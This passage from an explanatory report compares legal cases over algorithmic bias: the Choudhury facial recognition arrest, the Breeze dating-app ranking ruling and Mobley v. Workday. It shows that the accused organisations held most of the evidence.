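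His claim for damages does not depend entirely on the answer. According to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*, his lawyers allege false imprisonment and breaches of data protection law, the right to private life and the Equality Act. For false imprisonment, the police have to justify the arrest, and Choudhury doesn't have to prove that the software was biased. The data protection claim may raise the question of why his photograph was in the database. Police took it in 2021, when they wrongly arrested him after someone attacked him on a night out, and kept it after releasing him without charge. According to Bot Mutiny, the inspectorate's 2026 report found that forces were holding custody images they should have deleted. His claim had no reported outcome by early December 2026.

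A lawsuit over a false match can proceed without mentioning bias, as one American case shows. In Kentucky, a detective allegedly relied on a facial recognition match alone to identify Alain Vizcay Osorio as a cheque fraudster. Prosecutors dropped the charges when Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit, holding that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). On that reasoning, a match alone would be an inadequate basis for an arrest even if the software made mistakes equally often for every group.

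### Breeze and the pattern nobody disputed

A month before its final decision on Pocornie, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found indirect discrimination on much less evidence in a case about Breeze, a Dutch dating app with about 30,000 active users a month. Breeze shows each user only a few profiles a day. Its algorithm selects those it predicts will lead to a match, based on what users write about themselves and whom they have liked.

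Breeze itself asked the Institute for advice; no user had brought a complaint. Breeze asked because some users had said in a survey that they saw too little ethnic diversity, and its own check suggested that the app probably showed dark-skinned users less often. Breeze said that most of its users are light-skinned and that many people prefer to date within their own ethnic group, so dark-skinned users would get fewer matches and the algorithm would then show them to fewer people. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that neither Breeze nor the Institute cited research for this, although studies of online dating in America and Europe do support it.

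The algorithm had no access to photographs or data on ethnicity, so the Institute ruled out direct discrimination. It accepted Breeze's account of the pattern and found indirect discrimination. Breeze had offered no justification, so the Institute did not decide whether one existed. It told Breeze that the company was required, not just allowed, to correct the algorithm. A correction that only removed the disadvantage would not count as favouring dark-skinned users.

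The Breeze decision identified no wrong predictions, and the algorithm may have estimated everyone's chances of a match correctly. But a ranking can turn a small difference in those chances into a large difference in visibility. If one profile has a 10% chance of a match and another has 9%, an algorithm that can show only one will always show the first. The Institute treated this loss of visibility as unequal access to a service. Nobody disputed that a malfunction occurred in Pocornie's case, but Pocornie lost because the university persuaded the Institute that it had another cause.

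### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known complaint of this kind in the United States is Derek Mobley's against Workday. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software, and every one turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued in a federal court in California in 2023, and the complaint now concerns a group of people.

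In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination but let him pursue disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination. She also held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers, because its software allegedly did part of their hiring. At that stage Mobley only had to make his claim plausible, and the judge thought he had done so by pointing to so many rejections from jobs he said he was qualified for.

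These rejections are weak statistical evidence of bias. If employers reject 98% of all applications and decide independently, about 13% of people who apply for 100 jobs will get nothing but rejections. If they reject 95%, the figure is about 0.6%. The pymetrics study found that employers that share software don't decide independently, so long runs of rejections are probably more common than these figures suggest. The early-morning rejection suggests that no person read the application, but it doesn't show why the software rejected it.

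In May 2025 the judge allowed Mobley to notify other people over 40 who had applied through Workday since September 2020, so that they could join an age discrimination claim. Workday told the court that its tools had rejected 1.1 billion applications in that period. The judge did not decide whether the software discriminates, which Workday denies. But the order made the main issue whether Workday's recommendations put older applicants in general at a disadvantage. The records of many applicants are far better evidence of that than Mobley's 100 rejections.

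The federal government has meanwhile withdrawn from disparate impact cases. An executive order in April 2025 directed agencies to give them the lowest possible priority, and that September the EEOC told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact. Private lawsuits like Mobley's can continue because neither step changed the statutes. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court has accepted it for age discrimination since 2005. Rejected applicants mainly lose access to evidence, because the EEOC can demand an employer's records before anyone sues and they can't do so themselves.

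### Who held the evidence

| Case | What raised the suspicion | What answered it | Who held the key records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocornie | Her login trouble and general research on face detection | Login data and other causes, such as glasses | The university and Proctorio's maker |
| Choudhury | A false match and laboratory error rates | The officers' own comparison of the images (claim undecided) | The police |
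| Breeze | User comments and the company's own check | Nothing, as the company offered no justification | Breeze |
| Workday | More than 100 rejections | Nothing conclusive by May 2025 | Workday and the employers |

In all four cases, the organisation accused or suspected of bias, or its supplier, held most of the records that could confirm or refute the bias. The complainants knew what had happened to them and could read published research, but they couldn't rerun the software on their own data or see its errors about other people.

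The law can make this evidence available in several ways. A presumption of discrimination forced the university to produce data, although Pocornie's side still had to argue about a statistical report without being able to test the program. American plaintiffs who get past a motion to dismiss can demand internal documents, which may be much more useful but is slow and expensive. A duty to check in advance, like the one South Wales Police broke, creates evidence before anyone is harmed.

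Without such a duty, an organisation has a reason not to check for bias. Breeze examined its own algorithm and reported what it suspected, and its case was the only one of these four to end in a finding of algorithmic discrimination. A competitor that had never checked would have had nothing to report, and its users would have had little basis for a complaint because they see only the profiles the app shows them.
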